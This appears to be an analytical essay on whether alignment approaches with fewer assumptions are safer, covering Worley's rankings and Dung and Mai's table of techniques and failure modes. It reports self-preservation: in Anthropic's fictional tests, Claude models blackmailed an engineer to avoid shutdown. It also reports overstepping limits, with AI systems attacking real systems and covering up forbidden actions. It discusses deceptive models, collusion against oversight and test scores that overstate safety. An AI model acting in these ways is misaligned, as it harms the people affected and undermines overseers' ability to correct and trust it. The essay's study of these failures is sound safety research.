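An extra step can also make a shared assumption more likely to be true. Suppose that, unlike in the earlier version of the example, reading every answer doesn't make A's judges less reliable, so they keep their 60% chance of being reliable, but B adds a course for its judges. Because B's judges rate only a sample, the company has time to find out how the patients fared and show the judges which of their ratings were wrong. This raises their chance of being reliable to 90%. If trained behaviour has a 70% chance of carrying over, B has a 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% chance of success, slightly more than A.

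Small changes in these estimates could erase B's lead. With a 70% chance that behaviour carries over, B is ahead only if the course makes the judges more than about 86% likely to be reliable. In the original table, behaviour carried over in two thirds of the cases where the judges were reliable, and at that rate B would only tie with A.

The subset claim fails here for the same reason as the argument against studying that a student makes in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Both rely on *dominance*. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. An argument for nuclear disarmament can fail in the same way. Even if a country would be better off disarmed whether or not war came, it doesn't follow that it should disarm, because its weapons may make war less likely. The argument needs the further premise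 that war is equally likely whether or not the country disarms.

Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, require a single division of the world into states under which the choice doesn't affect the states' probabilities and one option dominates. They credit the philosopher Richard Jeffrey with a theory that also covers choices that affect the probabilities. In Jeffrey's own account, *Decision*, each option has its own probability distribution, conditional on choosing that option. The following table applies this to the medical example.

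| | Judges reliable, behaviour carries over | Judges reliable, behaviour does not carry over | Judges unreliable | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the company adopts A | 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| If the company adopts B | 63% | 27% | 10% | 63% |

A works in the first two columns and B only in the first, so A dominates B. But B is still more likely to succeed, because adopting it makes the first column so much more likely.

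A reader can't see this from a list of assumptions. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes three ways a state can be independent of an act. It is logically independent if every combination of the two is possible, probabilistically independent if learning about the act doesn't change the state's probability, and causally independent if the act has no influence on it. The wording of the assumptions shows only that the judges' reliability is logically independent of the choice between A and B, since they could be reliable or unreliable under either. The course makes their reliability depend on the choice both probabilistically and causally.

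### Are these just badly written lists?

A defender of the subset claim can reply that all these examples involve a mistake in the lists, and that the claim holds for corrected lists. If B works without reliable judges, its list shouldn't have included the assumption that the judges are reliable. A's list should have said that AI must be too weak to mislead the judges. And "the judges are reliable" had a different meaning for judges who had taken the course than for judges who hadn't.

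The defender is right that a correction is always possible. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* shows how to construct suitable states from the acts and their consequences. For example, a smoker may continue or quit, and may or may not get cancer. There are four states: the smoker gets cancer either way, neither way, only if they continue, or only if they quit. The smoker's decision does not affect which state is the actual one. In general, *a* acts and *c* consequences require at most *cᵃ* states. Two approaches that can each work or fail therefore also need four: both would work, only A would, only B would, or neither would. Ten approaches would need up to 1,024.

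But corrected lists are often no longer nested. Schmidtz and Wright's discussion of smoking shows why. If we divide the world into getting cancer and not getting it, smoking seems to dominate, because a smoker has the pleasure of smoking in both states. But if smoking causes cancer, the choice to smoke affects which state occurs. Schmidtz and Wright therefore divide the world into "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking doesn't cause cancer", which no individual's choice can affect. Smoking is then better if it doesn't cause cancer and worse if it does, so neither option dominates.

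The same thing happens to the medical examples.

| What the original lists missed | A's corrected list | The other approach's corrected list | Still nested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has a complete fallback | Judges are reliable | B: behaviour carries over | No |
| Strong AI misleads unaided judges | Judges are competent; AI is weak | E: judges are competent; AI is strong | No |
| B's course improves the judges | Judges would be reliable without the course | B: judges would be reliable after the course; behaviour carries over | No |

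To work out the last row in numbers, suppose the course never makes a reliable judge unreliable. Then there is a 60% chance that the judges would be reliable with or without the course, a 30% chance that they would be reliable only with it, and a 10% chance that they would be unreliable either way. If behaviour has a 70% chance of carrying over in each of these cases, there is an 18% chance that only A would work and a 21% chance that only B would. B's chance of success is therefore 3 percentage points higher, as before.

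Some corrections preserve the order. If strong AI misleads judges who read every answer unaided, it presumably also misleads the unaided judges who rate a sample in B. "AI is weak" then belongs on both lists, and A stays ahead of B, though it is no longer ahead of E. Or reading thousands of answers might give A's judges enough practice to be reliable in every situation where B's would be. Then B's version of the assumption implies A's, and A is again ahead under any prior. The order is at risk when a correction adds an assumption to A's list that B doesn't need, or removes one from B's list that A still needs.

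The defender could also change the approach instead of the list of assumptions, by having A's judges take the course too. A would then have a 90% chance of success and B would still have 63%, so the approach with fewer assumptions would again be more likely to succeed. This helps whenever the useful part of an extra step can be separated from the extra assumption. It doesn't work if the company can spare the judges for a course only because they no longer have to read every answer. Adding E's assistants to A wouldn't work either, because A would then be the same approach as E.

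Correcting the lists also removes much of the comparison's appeal. People can investigate whether doctors recognise good answers, for example by giving them cases with a known outcome. But *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* says that the states constructed from acts and consequences have "no familiar names", and its table numbers them instead. To show that A's corrected list is contained in B's, someone would have to establish that there is no situation in which only B would work. They would then already know that A is at least as likely to succeed, and would not need to compare the lists.

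## What happened when alignment approaches were ranked by added risks?

Between 2018 and 2020, Gordon Worley, who writes about epistemology and AI safety on LessWrong, compared alignment proposals by their assumptions. He set out his reasoning in a paper, then used it in a forum post to rank three approaches that researchers were discussing at the time. The post argues that one approach is riskier than another because it has the same risks plus one more, which is a plain case of the subset claim.

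Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most kinds of task, to bring either catastrophe or enormous benefits, with little in between. A *false positive* is believing that an alignment scheme will work when it won't, and a *false negative* is believing that it won't work when it would. A false negative delays safe AGI, while a false positive may lead people to build unsafe AGI, which Worley considers a far greater loss. He concludes that researchers should accept more false negatives to get fewer false positives, and should limit and choose their assumptions accordingly.

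In the 2018 version, Worley expects a method that depends on four variables to be more likely to produce aligned AGI than one that depends on five, all else equal, because its chance of success is a product of fewer probabilities. This argument for fewer assumptions compares only how many there are, and doesn't require the four to be among the five.

He also recommends replacing an assumption X with a simpler, more likely assumption W that implies X. No such W exists, because an assumption is never more likely than what it implies. For the same reason, his advice to replace two assumptions with one that implies both shortens the list but never makes it more likely to be true. Worley's 2019 revision of *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* omits both pieces of advice and the five-and-four example, but it still recommends reducing the number of variables.

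Worley argues that some assumptions can't be removed because nobody can know anything reliably without already knowing something reliably, a philosophical problem called epistemic circularity. People have to take a few *hinge propositions* for granted. Since nobody can adequately assess how likely these are to be true, he chooses among them by asking what would happen if each were false. Like the subset claim, this method is meant to produce a ranking without probabilities.

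### Fewer false positives or more successes?

Worley ranks assumptions by their risk of false positives, while the subset claim ranks approaches by their chance of success. The two rankings agree if people will use the approach regardless, because every failure is then a false positive. They can differ if someone reviews the approach before it is used.

Suppose one scheme has a 20% chance of working, a 75% chance of failing in a way that reviewers notice, and a 5% chance of failing after passing review (a false positive). For a second scheme, the figures are 60%, 30% and 10%. The first scheme has half the second's risk of a false positive but only a third of its chance of success.

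Which scheme is better depends on what happens after a rejection. A reader of the paper's 2018 forum announcement, also titled *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, commented that the most obvious way to avoid false positives is not to create AI at all, but that someone else would then eventually create an unsafe one. When Worley summarized the published paper in March 2020, another reader suggested supporting a research programme only if any AI it produced would be more likely to be safe than the AI that would otherwise arrive. A programme with a 1% chance of safe AI, a 1% chance of unsafe AI and a 98% chance of nothing is a bad idea if safe AI is probably coming anyway, but may be a good one if unsafe AI is probably coming. By this standard, the second scheme above is better because 86% of the cases that pass review work, compared with 80% for the first.

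The same reader remarked that if there are only two outcomes, the best strategy is to maximize the chance of the good one, whatever the size of the payoffs. In that case, Worley's aim is the same as the one behind the subset claim, and the enormous harm of a catastrophe matters only when waiting is also possible.

### An AI that stays undecided about morality

Worley's first example concerns *moral facts*, true statements about what people should do. People's values conflict, so an AI meant to act on them needs a way to resolve the conflicts. It also can't infer what people value from their behaviour without assuming something about what is good or reasonable. Its designers could assume that moral facts exist and that the AI can discover them, assume that there are none, or leave the question open.

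In Worley's illustration, Alice wants to be the only one who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only one who eats pie. An AI could easily satisfy both. But suppose it wrongly believes that the Golden Rule, "do unto others as you would have them do unto you", is a moral fact. It may reason that Alice can't really want cake because she doesn't want others to eat it, and that the same is true of Bob and pie, and so give neither of them what they want.

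Now suppose that the Golden Rule is a moral fact, but the designers assumed that there are no moral facts. The AI notices that Alice and Bob both value fairness and adopts fairness as its norm. Alice wants pie and Bob wants cake. The AI could treat them equally by allowing them both foods or by forbidding them both foods, but only forbidding them agrees with the Golden Rule. The AI may therefore choose wrongly, but the mistake is smaller because moral facts still influence the human values it learns from.

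An undecided AI can start with the fairness norm and switch if it finds evidence of a moral fact. Worley concludes that this design has the lowest risk of a false positive, while the design that assumes moral facts has the highest.

Only the undecided design drops an assumption. The other two make opposite assumptions, so neither list of assumptions can contain the other. Worley came to this distinction gradually. *RFC*, a draft he posted for comments in 2018, considered only two options and recommended assuming that no moral facts exist. A reader objected that an AI that could never treat anything as a moral fact would be treating that rule as a moral fact. Worley replied that the AI might well come to believe in moral facts, and that he meant only that an alignment scheme should not depend on their existence. This is close to the undecided design he later added to the paper.

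Unlike an AI that assumes moral facts exist, one that leaves the question open has to find norms elsewhere at first, and if moral facts do exist, it has to recognize them and change its behaviour. If it keeps to a fairness norm that violates them, the AI that assumed moral facts from the start may do better. Worley acknowledges that leaving the question open may be a "much less direct route" if moral facts exist, but he counts this as a loss of efficiency rather than a failure, and his ranking depends on that choice.

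### AI minds and Goodhart's curse

Worley's other example is whether alignment schemes should assume that AGI will have a mind, by which he means conscious experience. Some schemes don't need the AI to have a mind, such as writing values directly into the program or using inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what people want from what they do. Other schemes, which Worley calls philosophical, would engage with the AI's own understanding of the world and of what matters.

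A scheme that ignores minds should work equally well whether or not AGI turns out to have a mind. A philosophical scheme will probably fail if AGI doesn't have one, because it tries to influence something that isn't there. The schemes that ignore minds therefore look safer. This is the subset claim's reasoning, with "AGI has a mind" as the extra assumption.

Worley then reverses the verdict because of *Goodhart's curse*, Yudkowsky's term for the combination of two older observations. According to Goodhart's law, a measure of success stops being a good measure once people aim at it. When the colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed. The *optimizer's curse* is that the option with the best estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose two projects are both worth 10, and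 each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Someone who picks the project with the higher estimate will expect 11 in three cases out of four and 9 in the other, an average of 10.5, but will always get 10.

Researchers who modify an AI's program will keep the changes that make it look most aligned to them. An AI that learns from behaviour will choose whichever model of human values best fits its observations. Both processes optimize for a stand-in for human values, and Worley infers that the resulting AI will reliably diverge from the values themselves. He therefore recommends assuming that AGI will have a mind, despite the higher risk of a false positive. In his first version, Worley also based the reversal on the failure of early symbolic AI. People had found it impossible to program intelligence by hand in enough detail, and he expected the same of alignment.

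The reversal shows that the shorter list of assumptions was incomplete. Schemes that ignore minds also assume that optimizing a stand-in for human values doesn't lead too far from those values. Without this assumption, the list was insufficient and could not support the first verdict.

Whether adding it changes the order depends on whether philosophical schemes need it as well. The table assumes that nothing else can go wrong.

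| Situation | Scheme that ignores minds | Philosophical scheme, if it escapes the curse | Philosophical scheme, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI has a mind, stand-in stays close to human values | works | works | works |
| AGI has a mind, stand-in diverges | fails | works | fails |
| AGI has no mind, stand-in stays close | works | fails | fails |
| AGI has no mind, stand-in diverges | fails | fails | fails |

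If philosophical schemes escape the curse, each kind of scheme works in a situation where the other fails, and choosing between them requires comparing probabilities. Worley would then have to say that AGI is more likely to have a mind than the stand-in is to stay close to what it stands for, although he introduced his method for questions whose probabilities nobody can adequately assess. If philosophical schemes don't escape the curse, the scheme that ignores minds works wherever philosophical schemes work, and his original verdict holds.

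Trying to influence an AI's understanding of what matters probably doesn't avoid the curse, because researchers would still have to judge whether they had succeeded and would keep whatever looked best to them. Worley's argument against changing the program applies almost unchanged. The curse also isn't enough to support his conclusion. In the example with the two projects, the chooser is disappointed but still gets a project as good as the other one. To conclude that an alignment scheme will fail, one must also assume that the gap between the stand-in and human values is large, or that even a small gap is disastrous.

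A reader of Worley's July 2018 draft on minds, also titled *RFC*, doubted that philosophical schemes exist. The draft cited two papers as examples, but the reader thought that whether their schemes worked would not depend on the AI having a mind, because the papers used words such as "values" only as names for mathematical objects. Worley conceded that he should perhaps do more to show that philosophical schemes are feasible. He had concentrated on arguing that the alternatives were unlikely to work.

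### The ranking of 2020

In June 2020 Worley applied the method to three broad approaches. He defined alignment informally as "caring about the same things". He defined a false positive as a scheme that people try, believing it will work, but that leaves them no better off, or worse off, than if they had tried nothing.

| Approach | What its developers would do | How Worley thought it might fail |
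|---|---|---|
| Ambitious value learning | Build an AI that learns what humans want and gives it to them | No rule for inferring values works for every human; observations contain too little information; what the AI learns doesn't carry over to new situations |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | Build an AI, combine it with humans into a more capable and more aligned system, train a new AI to match that system, and repeat | Humans can't steer the system strongly enough, either while it is growing more capable or after a new AI has been trained; competition leads them to choose less aligned AI |
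| Normative embedded agency | Give an AI rules for making decisions that keep its decisions in line with human interests | Nobody finds suitable rules; researchers wrongly believe they have found them; nobody can check progress along the way |

The researcher Paul Christiano proposed iterated distillation and amplification. Worley included related methods with it, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. The closest existing work he could find to normative embedded agency was MIRI's research on decision-making.

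Worley ranked value learning as the safest and normative embedded agency as the riskiest. He argued for each pair separately:

- **Value learning is safer than iteration.** An AI built by iteration must also infer what humans care about from observing them. In addition, it may come to optimize for other things while its abilities grow from round to round.
- **Iteration is safer than normative embedded agency.** Iteration takes small steps, and humans can stop and check before the AI becomes too powerful to control. Normative embedded agency has to get a long chain of predictions right in advance.
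- **Value learning is safer than normative embedded agency.** Value learning needs a rule only for inferring values, while the other approach needs rules for every kind of decision. That means writing a larger program, which has more places where something can go wrong.

Worley included the last comparison to check that the ranking was consistent. It begins a little like a containment argument, since he believed that suitable rules for every decision would include a rule for inferring values. But value learning also needs enough observations of human behaviour, and an AI with its rules built in might need fewer. Program size is a rough guide to the number of possible errors, but it doesn't give an order that holds regardless of the prior. Chances to stop and check are an advantage, but how much they help depends on whether people would notice a problem and act on it.

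### Is learning once the same as learning with correction?

Only the comparison between value learning and iteration relies on one approach, iteration, having all the risks of the other. Worley's lists of possible failures don't directly support this, since none of the three problems he listed for value learning appears among the three for iteration. He attributed them to iteration when he compared the two, by saying that iteration "suffers from the same false positive risks".

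This is true only in a loose sense. In both approaches, the AI has to learn what humans care about. An approach that gives it one attempt assumes that the available observations are enough and that the AI interprets them correctly the first time. In an approach with repeated rounds, people can see what the AI got wrong and correct it before the next round, so the approach assumes only that the AI eventually learns what they care about. An AI that can learn human values in one attempt can presumably also learn them with correction, but the reverse doesn't follow.

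Value learning thus needs the stronger version of the shared assumption, while iteration needs the weaker version plus the assumption that repeated rounds introduce no other aims. Neither approach's assumptions imply the other's. For example, if the AI misunderstands people at first, but people correct it and the later rounds go well, only iteration works.

An invented example shows how close the comparison can be. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of learning what people care about on its first attempt. If it fails, people notice 70% of the time and give it a second attempt, again with a 60% chance. Its chance with correction is

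60% + 40% × 70% × 60% = 76.8%.

Now suppose iteration takes ten rounds, each with an independent 98% chance of introducing no unwanted aim. All ten go well about 82% of the time, which gives iteration a 63% chance of success, slightly more than value learning's 60%. If the chance per round is 97%, iteration's chance of success falls to about 57%, below value learning's.

Worley's argument for the next pair shows the same problem. He prefers iteration to normative embedded agency because people can stop and check, but he ignores this advantage when he compares iteration with value learning. Value learning allows the same checks only if its AI keeps learning and accepts corrections, rather than learning values in one attempt. Worley's order is more plausible in that case, but his definition of value learning, an AI that "learns what humans want and gives it to them", fits both versions.

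The ranking is also in tension with his paper. In the 2019 revision, Worley uses an AI that infers human values from behaviour as one of his two examples of Goodhart's curse, and concludes that such schemes will reliably go wrong. The following year he ranked that kind of scheme safest of the three without mentioning the curse. The two positions are compatible if the curse is at least as bad for the other approaches, but he needed to argue for that.

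### Caveats and replies

Worley presented the ranking mainly as a demonstration of the method, although he believed value learning was safer than iteration. He wrote that the analysis was not very specific and that readers might accuse him of comparing straw versions of the approaches. He called normative embedded agency "a bit of a straw category" that probably no one would try on its own, because the research behind it was more likely to support the other two approaches than to replace them. He also left out at least one approach, building an AI that emulates the human brain, because he had not thought about it enough.

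Some of these caveats reflect replies he received when he asked on the forum beforehand what the main approaches to alignment were. One reader suspected that nobody was pursuing the third approach as he described it. Another pointed out that every agent has some way of making decisions, so having one can't distinguish an approach. The same reader said that MIRI was trying to become less confused about basic concepts and would work out how to build an AI later. A third suggested sorting approaches by other features, such as whether the AI needs to model humans at all and whether it carries out limited tasks or pursues open-ended goals. The distinction between limited and open-ended goals also matters when comparing value learning with iteration, because an AI with a limited task may not need to learn everything that people care about.

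Worley hoped that others would analyse specific methods in more detail, and he invited readers to argue about value learning and iteration in the comments. LessWrong's archive for that month lists the post with five points and no comments. In a profile from March 2025, Worley describes the Phenomenological AI Safety Research Institute, which he had launched without funding alongside the 2018 paper, as "currently-dormant".

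Some people still defend iteration. One has argued on the forum that an aligned model can supervise a slightly more capable one, which can then supervise the next, so that no single step is very large. This argument depends on the size of each step and the reliability of the supervision, and the 2020 comparison included neither.

Other papers compare alignment approaches in different ways. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) examines whether each proposal would train an AI towards the right goal and whether the AI would adopt that goal. It orders the proposals only for teaching purposes. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines which techniques would fail in the same circumstances.

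## What does the claim say about today's alignment techniques?

Worley described each approach's weaknesses in different terms, which made it hard to check whether one approach's risks included another's. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, by Leonard Dung of Ruhr University Bochum and Florian Mai of the University of Bonn, avoids this problem by comparing seven alignment techniques against the same seven failure modes. Their table looks much like the one fvncc suggested in 2023. Dung and Mai wanted to know which techniques would fail together. They don't make the subset claim, but readers can apply it to their table.

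### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

| Technique | How it works |
|---|---|
| RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) | People rate a model's outputs, and training makes the model produce more of what they rated highly |
| RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) | An AI does some or all of the rating, following rules that people wrote |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weak supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor |
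| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find patterns in a model's internal activity that go with concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides a hard task among weaker AIs, a new AI learns from the combined result, and the process repeats |

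Approach B in the medical example is a simple form of RLHF, which developers now use by default. Dung and Mai know of no leading model trained through debate or iterated amplification.

A *failure mode* is a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. We can apply the subset claim by treating the absence of each failure mode as an assumption.

| Failure mode | Corresponding assumption |
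|---|---|
| **Safety tax:** developers can't or won't pay what the technique costs, often in lost performance | Developers will pay |
| **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | AI stays within the technique's limits and improves gradually |
| **Deception:** early in training, models begin to pretend that they share human goals | Models don't pretend early on |
| **Collusion:** AI systems work together to defeat oversight | They don't |
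| **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas | Narrow training doesn't spoil behaviour elsewhere |
| **Checking:** judging a piece of work isn't much easier than doing it | Judging is much easier |
| **Generalization:** alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | It carries over safely |

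In the table of marks, ✗ means a technique suffers from the failure mode, ✓ means it doesn't, and a question mark means it's unclear. Brackets show where the paper's text contradicts its table.

| | Tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent | Checking | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| RLAIF | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Weak-to-strong | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
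| Debate | ? | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? (text: ✗) | ✓ | ? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Iterated amplification | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ (text: ✗) | ✓ (text: ✗) | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

The October 2025 preprint and the 2026 conference proceedings version have the same marks and the same contradictions. According to the text, the AIs that work on subtasks in iterated amplification may deceive people or collude, and early deception may defeat every technique except debate and Scientist AI. The two ticks for iterated amplification are therefore probably mistakes. For Scientist AI, the text gives two reasons to count capability as a failure mode. A very capable system might develop goals even though nobody intended it to, and a superintelligent chatbot without goals could still manipulate people.

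### What the marks rank

Seven techniques make 21 pairs. The table below shows how many of them the subset claim ranks.

| | Marks as printed | Iterated amplification corrected | Scientist AI corrected too |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list strictly inside the other | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Identical lists | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Depends on a question mark | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| No ranking | 10 | 10 | 11 |

In every version, representation engineering ranks above RLHF, and RLHF ranks above RLAIF and weak-to-strong training, which tie with each other. With the corrections, representation engineering also ranks above iterated amplification. The three remaining undecided pairs depend on whether developers can afford debate. If they can, debate ranks above RLAIF and weak-to-strong training, and if they can't, Scientist AI ranks above debate.

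Dung and Mai call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising in theory because these have the fewest failure modes. But if the text is right about deception and collusion, iterated amplification has four, while representation engineering has only two.

A company that relied on the containments would replace AI raters with human raters, and would prefer representation engineering to both. It should first check whether the table meets the conditions of the proof.

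### A chance of failure isn't certain failure

The proof requires the technique with the longer list of assumptions to fail whenever an assumption on the shorter list is false, but a ✗ means only that there is a non-negligible chance of failure. The same mark also covers quite different levels of concern. For weak-to-strong training, Dung and Mai call capability jumps a "central" failure mode but collusion only a "possible" one, and they think good enough feedback might prevent deception.

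Suppose there is a 40% chance that judging work isn't much easier than doing it. In that case, RLHF fails three times out of four because its human raters miss too much, while RLAIF fails one time out of four. Suppose also that there is an independent 20% chance that AI systems collude, which always makes RLAIF fail but never affects RLHF, and that nothing else can go wrong. RLHF then has a 70% chance of success and RLAIF has 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, so RLAIF is slightly more likely to succeed even though it has one more failure mode.

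A defender of the ranking could reply that small chances of failure add up. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that even a very low failure rate leads to many failures when people use a system millions of times. A technique that fails once in a million uses has about a 37% chance of getting through a million uses without a failure, and almost no chance of getting through ten million. If success means that nothing ever goes wrong, a ✗ therefore means almost certain failure. But a tick also allows a negligible chance of failure, which adds up in the same way, so a technique might fail even if every assumption on its list were true.

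### Conditions the table leaves out

Dung and Mai describe their list of failure modes as "not exhaustive". They included general ones, which can affect many kinds of technique, and left out those specific to one family. This suits their purpose because general failure modes are the most likely to make several techniques fail together. But for the subset claim, the omitted failure modes matter because they are the ones that would keep one technique's list from being a subset of another's.

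Dung and Mai's introduction mentions one such entry, that representation engineering might fail if behaviour that matters for safety has no stable internal representation that researchers can find. RLHF doesn't need one, because its raters look only at outputs. If this condition were added as an eighth column, representation engineering would get a ✗ where the other six techniques have a ✓, and it would lose its four containments. The omission also affects the existing marks. They expect representation engineering to work at any level of capability because it detects the circuits that drive a behaviour, but it's still an open question whether it does.

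The two techniques that tie also each have a need of their own. RLAIF needs written rules that describe good behaviour well enough. Weak-to-strong training needs the strong model to learn more than its supervisor knows, which experiments have confirmed for some tasks and not for others. If each need had its own column, neither technique's list of needs would contain the other's.

Adding columns to the table can turn a containment into an unranked pair, or a tie into either. But it can never rank an unranked pair, because each technique still has a ✗ where the other has a ✓. A short table of general conditions will therefore tend to show more containments than a complete one.

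### How finely should assumptions be divided?

Even the two containments that don't involve representation engineering depend on how Dung and Mai define one column, "extreme or discontinuous" capability development, which covers both how capable AI becomes and how suddenly it improves. RLHF has trouble with highly capable AI because people can't reward a model for making true statements if they can't assess whether the statements are true. Dung and Mai write that the speed of progress isn't especially relevant here.

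In RLAIF, AI raters may be able to judge outputs that people can't, but Dung and Mai know of no demonstration that it works when the rater is much weaker than the model it rates. If AI advances quickly, one generation may be unable to rate a far more capable successor. Weak-to-strong training has the same weakness, since each generation helps to train the next.

The following table separates the two conditions and assumes that nothing else goes wrong.

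| Situation | RLHF | RLAIF and weak-to-strong |
|---|---|---|
| People can judge the outputs, progress is gradual | works | work |
| People can judge the outputs, progress comes in a jump | works | fail |
| People can't judge the outputs, progress is gradual | fails | work |
| People can't judge the outputs, progress comes in a jump | fails | fail |

RLAIF works in the third row but RLHF doesn't, so RLHF's success set no longer contains RLAIF's. The original table showed a ranking because it gave two problems the same name.

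The split also affects debate. Dung and Mai think a debate could become too difficult for its human judge to follow, just as a gorilla couldn't judge a debate between people. Like RLHF's problem, this one depends on how capable the AI is, so debate no longer ranks above RLAIF or weak-to-strong training, even if developers can afford it.

Assumptions can be divided indefinitely, but most divisions don't change how techniques rank. Dividing an assumption can change the order of two techniques only if they need different parts of it.

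Even then, the order can stay the same. Under "deception", RLHF fails if a model can fool people who read its answers, while representation engineering fails if a model can fool researchers who measure its internal activity. Suppose any model that can fool the researchers can also fool the readers. Then if models can't fool the readers, as RLHF assumes, they can't fool the researchers either. On this point, representation engineering needs the weaker assumption, as the original table suggests. When a column covers two conditions, one should therefore ask whether either could be true without the other, and which technique would work in that case.

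### The safety tax

The first column differs from the others because the technique itself may be sound, but nobody uses it. Dung and Mai give the example of building only AI that is no more capable than the systems of 2010. Such systems can't cause a catastrophe, but the proposal is hopeless because more capable systems are so valuable that many developers would build them anyway.

Whether this column belongs in the comparison depends on what counts as success. If an approach succeeds whenever it would be safe *if developers used it*, the column doesn't belong, and removing it raises the number of containments in the corrected table from six to 13. Scientist AI then ranks above RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and debate, and iterated amplification ranks above RLAIF and weak-to-strong training. Cost is the main reason the subset claim can't rank these techniques, because the ones that avoid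 several technical problems tend to be the ones developers are least likely to pay for.

But if success means that the AI people actually build is safe, the column has to stay, since otherwise the 2010 proposal would beat almost everything. Willingness to pay then also has to be divided, because Dung and Mai describe debate's safety tax as moderate and Scientist AI's as high. A developer might accept the tax for debate but not for Scientist AI, and then only debate would work, if nothing else went wrong. Scientist AI therefore no longer ranks above debate, even if debate's safety tax is a real obstacle.

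With all these corrections, the subset claim doesn't put any of the seven techniques ahead of another.

The burden an approach places on developers also changes as research advances, so a mark in this column may soon be out of date. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train models out of ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. This supports the view that some fixes through further training add little burden. It doesn't reduce the burden of Scientist AI, because that requires building AI differently from the start.

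### Does alignment training carry over safely?

Six of the seven techniques have a ✗ under generalization. Only Scientist AI doesn't, because it aims to build a system without goals instead of training one to have good goals. The other six make an assumption similar to approach B's in the medical example, that trained behaviour carries over to new questions.

Safety training that had been enough for models that mostly chatted didn't reliably make Anthropic's Claude models behave well as agents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can, for instance, blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. Claude 4 models sometimes did this. At the time, nearly all of their safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. The researchers think the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining,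 which probably included science fiction about AIs that misbehave.

The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%. The researchers got the same improvement from conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, using only 3 million tokens (pieces of words) instead of 85 million.

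The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that was not trained on those dilemmas. The test alone would have made the assumption look safer than it was.

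Claude's constitution is Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Training on documents about it and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues' best methods also carried over to a benchmark not used in training, to audits with longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. However, these results are for failures that people have already identified and can measure. Kutasov and colleagues say their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

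Other work from Anthropic is less encouraging. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

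Alignment training therefore does not always carry over safely in today's models. Some training does in some situations, and researchers are getting better at finding such training, but nobody can yet say how far it will carry over in much more capable systems.

If two techniques both fail whenever training carries over badly, doubting that it will carry over safely doesn't change which is more likely to succeed, just as an attack that defeats both ways of storing passwords doesn't change which is safer. But the doubt does affect how much the difference between them matters. Suppose one technique has an 80% chance of success if training carries over safely and another has a 50% chance, while a third, like Scientist AI, doesn't need this assumption and has a 30% chance either way.

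| Chance that training carries over safely | First technique | Second technique | Third technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 45% | 30% |
| 20% | 16% | 10% | 30% |

The first technique stays ahead of the second in both rows, but its lead shrinks from 27 percentage points to six. The third moves from last place to first. Someone who is pessimistic about generalization should therefore spend less time ranking the six techniques that rely on it and more time finding alternatives.

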